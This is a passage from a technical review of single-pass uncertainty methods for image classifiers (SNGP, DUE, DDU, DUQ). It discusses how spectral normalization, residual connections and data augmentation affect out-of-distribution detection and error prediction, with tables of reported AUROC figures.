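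The method for scoring a model's output can matter more than normalization. The figures for photographs use the largest class probability as the score. With the Dempster–Shafer metric, which is based on the total size of the class scores, Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.984 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. IsoMax+, which changes only the training loss, reached 0.918 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, compared with 0.902 for SNGP. But IsoMax+ was far too underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.525.

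### Evidence from two dimensions

Liu and colleagues trained 12-layer residual networks on two two-dimensional datasets, the half-moons and a pair of flat, oval clouds of points. With a Gaussian process but no normalization, uncertainty still followed the distance from the decision boundary. Adding normalization made the map of uncertainty resemble that of an exact Gaussian process on the original points.

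Here normalization plausibly improved the uncertainty estimates by reducing collapse, as intended. But the setting is favourable, because the network expands two-dimensional inputs to 128 dimensions rather than compressing them, and straight-line distance between points is exactly the distance that matters.

It's unclear whether normalization raises L1 for photographs, since Smith and colleagues' search for collisions found similar ratios with and without normalization at the usual coefficients. The tables that compare SNGP, DUE and DDU with other methods report accuracy, calibration and AUROC, but no measured L1, L2 or distortion.

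### The contribution of residual connections

Early evidence for the bi-Lipschitz condition often came from comparing networks that also differed in architecture. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two earlier methods that combine a network with a Gaussian process, GPDNN and SV-DKL, on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers. DUE is GPDNN with a bi-Lipschitz constraint on the network and simpler training.

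| Method | VGG-19, unconstrained | Wide ResNet, spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 |

SV-DKL's out-of-distribution detection improved from chance level to good, and accuracy rose by about two percentage points. The improvement in detection shows how badly a distance-based output layer can fail on unsuitable features. But VGG-19 has no skip connections, so the comparison changes both the architecture and the normalization.

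In the SNGP experiments on the same pair of datasets, a Wide ResNet with a Gaussian process and no normalization reached 0.964, slightly more than DUE. This suggests that residual connections mattered more than normalization, although the comparison isn't exact because the two methods approximate the Gaussian process differently. Charpentier and colleagues (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, also credit residual connections with most of the benefit.

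A skip connection can preserve differences between inputs even without a cap on the residual branch's Lipschitz constant, because training may seldom produce a branch that cancels them. The network would then have a reasonable lower bound L1 on ordinary images but no guarantee for other inputs. In that case, the lower bound could matter as much as its advocates believe, even if spectral normalization contributes little to it.

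Mukhoti and colleagues make a similar comparison using images of digits and clothing. The feature densities of the two kinds of image were clearly different in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization but overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, which lack residual connections. This too is evidence for combining residual connections with normalization, not for normalization alone.

### Detection results for DDU

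Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether SNGP's and DUQ's special output layers are necessary. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and averaged the AUROC over 25 runs. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of an ordinary classifier | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
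| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five networks (entropy) | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU matched the ensemble using only a single network, and it had the same 96.0% accuracy as the ordinary classifier. So a simple density estimate is enough to compete with SNGP. We can't tell from the table how much spectral normalization contributed, because DDU differs from the ordinary classifier in both its features and its score.

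SNGP also outperformed an ordinary classifier less consistently than in Liu and colleagues' own tests. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and Tiny ImageNet as the out-of-distribution set, SNGP's AUROC was 0.789, compared with 0.815 for the ordinary classifier and 0.831 for DDU.

DDU's results depend strongly on the implementation. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues report an AUROC of only 0.663 for DDU on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, compared with 0.925 for SNGP and 0.937 for an ensemble. Their networks were less accurate (88% to 91% for most methods) and used 100 features instead of 640. Either difference might explain part of the gap, but DDU's score can fall from 0.979 to 0.663, so it needs testing on each new network.

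### Separating right from wrong predictions

A model's uncertainty can also help identify predictions that are likely to be wrong. Postels and colleagues tested this on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. The AUROC in the next table is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. The last two columns show results for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The simulated scenes become darker and rainier.

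| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Corrupted street scenes | Simulated street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of an ordinary classifier | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with random units switched off and compares the answers. DDU did worse than an ordinary classifier everywhere, and worse than chance on the simulated scenes. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only single-pass method that consistently beats the ordinary classifier, although SNGP did very slightly worse than the classifier on the simulated scenes.

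One explanation for DDU's failure is that it ignores the prediction. Features contain much information that is irrelevant to whether the answer is correct. A blurred photograph of a ship may be unlike anything in the training set but still easy to classify, and a sharp photograph of a catlike dog may closely resemble the training data but still be misclassified. SNGP's uncertainty is part of its prediction, so it reflects distance from both the training data and the decision boundary. All these methods also treat the trained weights as certain, whereas ensembles compare several sets of weights.

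The result is compatible with the developers' claims about their methods. Mukhoti and colleagues use feature density only to measure unfamiliarity, and use the classifier's probabilities to measure ambiguity. Liu and colleagues say that distance from the boundary is the better guide when test inputs resemble the training data, and that distance from the training data is better when the inputs may have changed. A user who wants warnings about errors should therefore not rely on feature density alone. But the test gives little information about collapse, because a network that preserved every distance could still place correctly and incorrectly classified inputs close together.

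Single-pass methods are faster at inference than methods that need several passes, an advantage these tables leave out. Postels and colleagues measured 0.44 milliseconds per image for SNGP and 5.17 for Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary classifier. However, SNGP roughly doubled the training time.

### Whether stronger regularization helps

If the bi-Lipschitz condition improves uncertainty estimates, enforcing it more strictly should improve them further, at least until it restricts the network too much. Postels and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with different regularization strengths and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. For each method, they correlated regularization strength with how well uncertainty separated correct from incorrect predictions. The correlation was −0.83 for DUQ, −0.30 for DDU and 0.58 for SNGP.

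Spectral normalization had opposite effects in SNGP and DDU, so the experiment doesn't support a general benefit from stricter normalization. It is unclear which method benefited from stricter normalization, because the signs could refer to the normalization coefficient or to the regularization strength, and a smaller coefficient means stronger regularization. If they refer to the coefficient, uncertainty was better with looser normalization in SNGP and with stricter normalization in DDU, and the reverse is true if they refer to the strength.

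For DUQ, the strong correlation suggests that a heavier penalty made the uncertainty estimates worse. When Postels and colleagues chose the penalty weight by validation loss, the best value was 0, meaning no penalty.

They suggest that the regularization fails because straight-line distance has little meaning for images. That may well be true, but this experiment cannot show it. The networks had three ReLU layers and no skip connections, so spectral normalization limited only L2. The networks also reduced 784 pixels to 100 features, which rules out a positive L1 on the whole input space. Varying the coefficient therefore tested the strength of the upper bound but not the lower bound.

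The reconstruction penalty in the MIR method gave the clearest positive correlation, 0.76. However, MIR's uncertainty was no better than SNGP's on any of the four corrupted or simulated datasets, because MIR also relies on feature density.

### Alternatives to spectral normalization

Data augmentation improved detection on photographs more reliably than spectral normalization. Liu and colleagues trained their models on images altered by AugMix, which mixes several random distortions of each image. In a network with a Gaussian process but no spectral normalization, AugMix raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.964 to 0.978 when the network was trained on CIFAR-10, and from 0.835 to 0.855 when it was trained on CIFAR-100. Adding spectral normalization then lowered the first score to 0.976 and raised the second to 0.870.

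They expected the effects of augmentation and normalization to overlap, since both should make feature distances more meaningful, and they report that augmentation narrowed the gap between the models with and without normalization. But when the models were trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, the gap grew from 0.011 to 0.015. All of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs on CIFAR-100, so the experiment can't show whether the effects overlap.

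The BLNN allows a more direct test because it sets L1 and L2 in advance. We could hold L2 fixed, raise L1 and see whether detection improves. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi's image experiments rarely use the lower bound in full, so good detection there would not show that a guaranteed L1 caused it.

Probabilistic skip connections, which Jimenez and Katzfuss proposed in 2025, avoid retraining by attaching the uncertainty model to an earlier layer of a trained network, where neural collapse is weaker. But features from earlier layers contain more detail that is irrelevant to the class, so an unusual background may raise the uncertainty as much as an unusual object. Earlier layers also tend to be much larger. Fitting DDU's Gaussians to the 40,960 values before a Wide ResNet's final pooling would require a covariance matrix with about 1.7 billion entries for each class, and CIFAR-10's 5,000 training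 images per class are far too few to determine it. Using an earlier layer therefore requires compressing its features or choosing a simpler density model.

For large pretrained models, leaving the weights unchanged is attractive because retraining is expensive. Enforcing the bounds during training can also greatly reduce accuracy, as it did in Newhouse and colleagues' transformers. Pretraining may already provide some of the bounds' intended benefits because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it uses a large external dataset to teach a model which inputs are similar.
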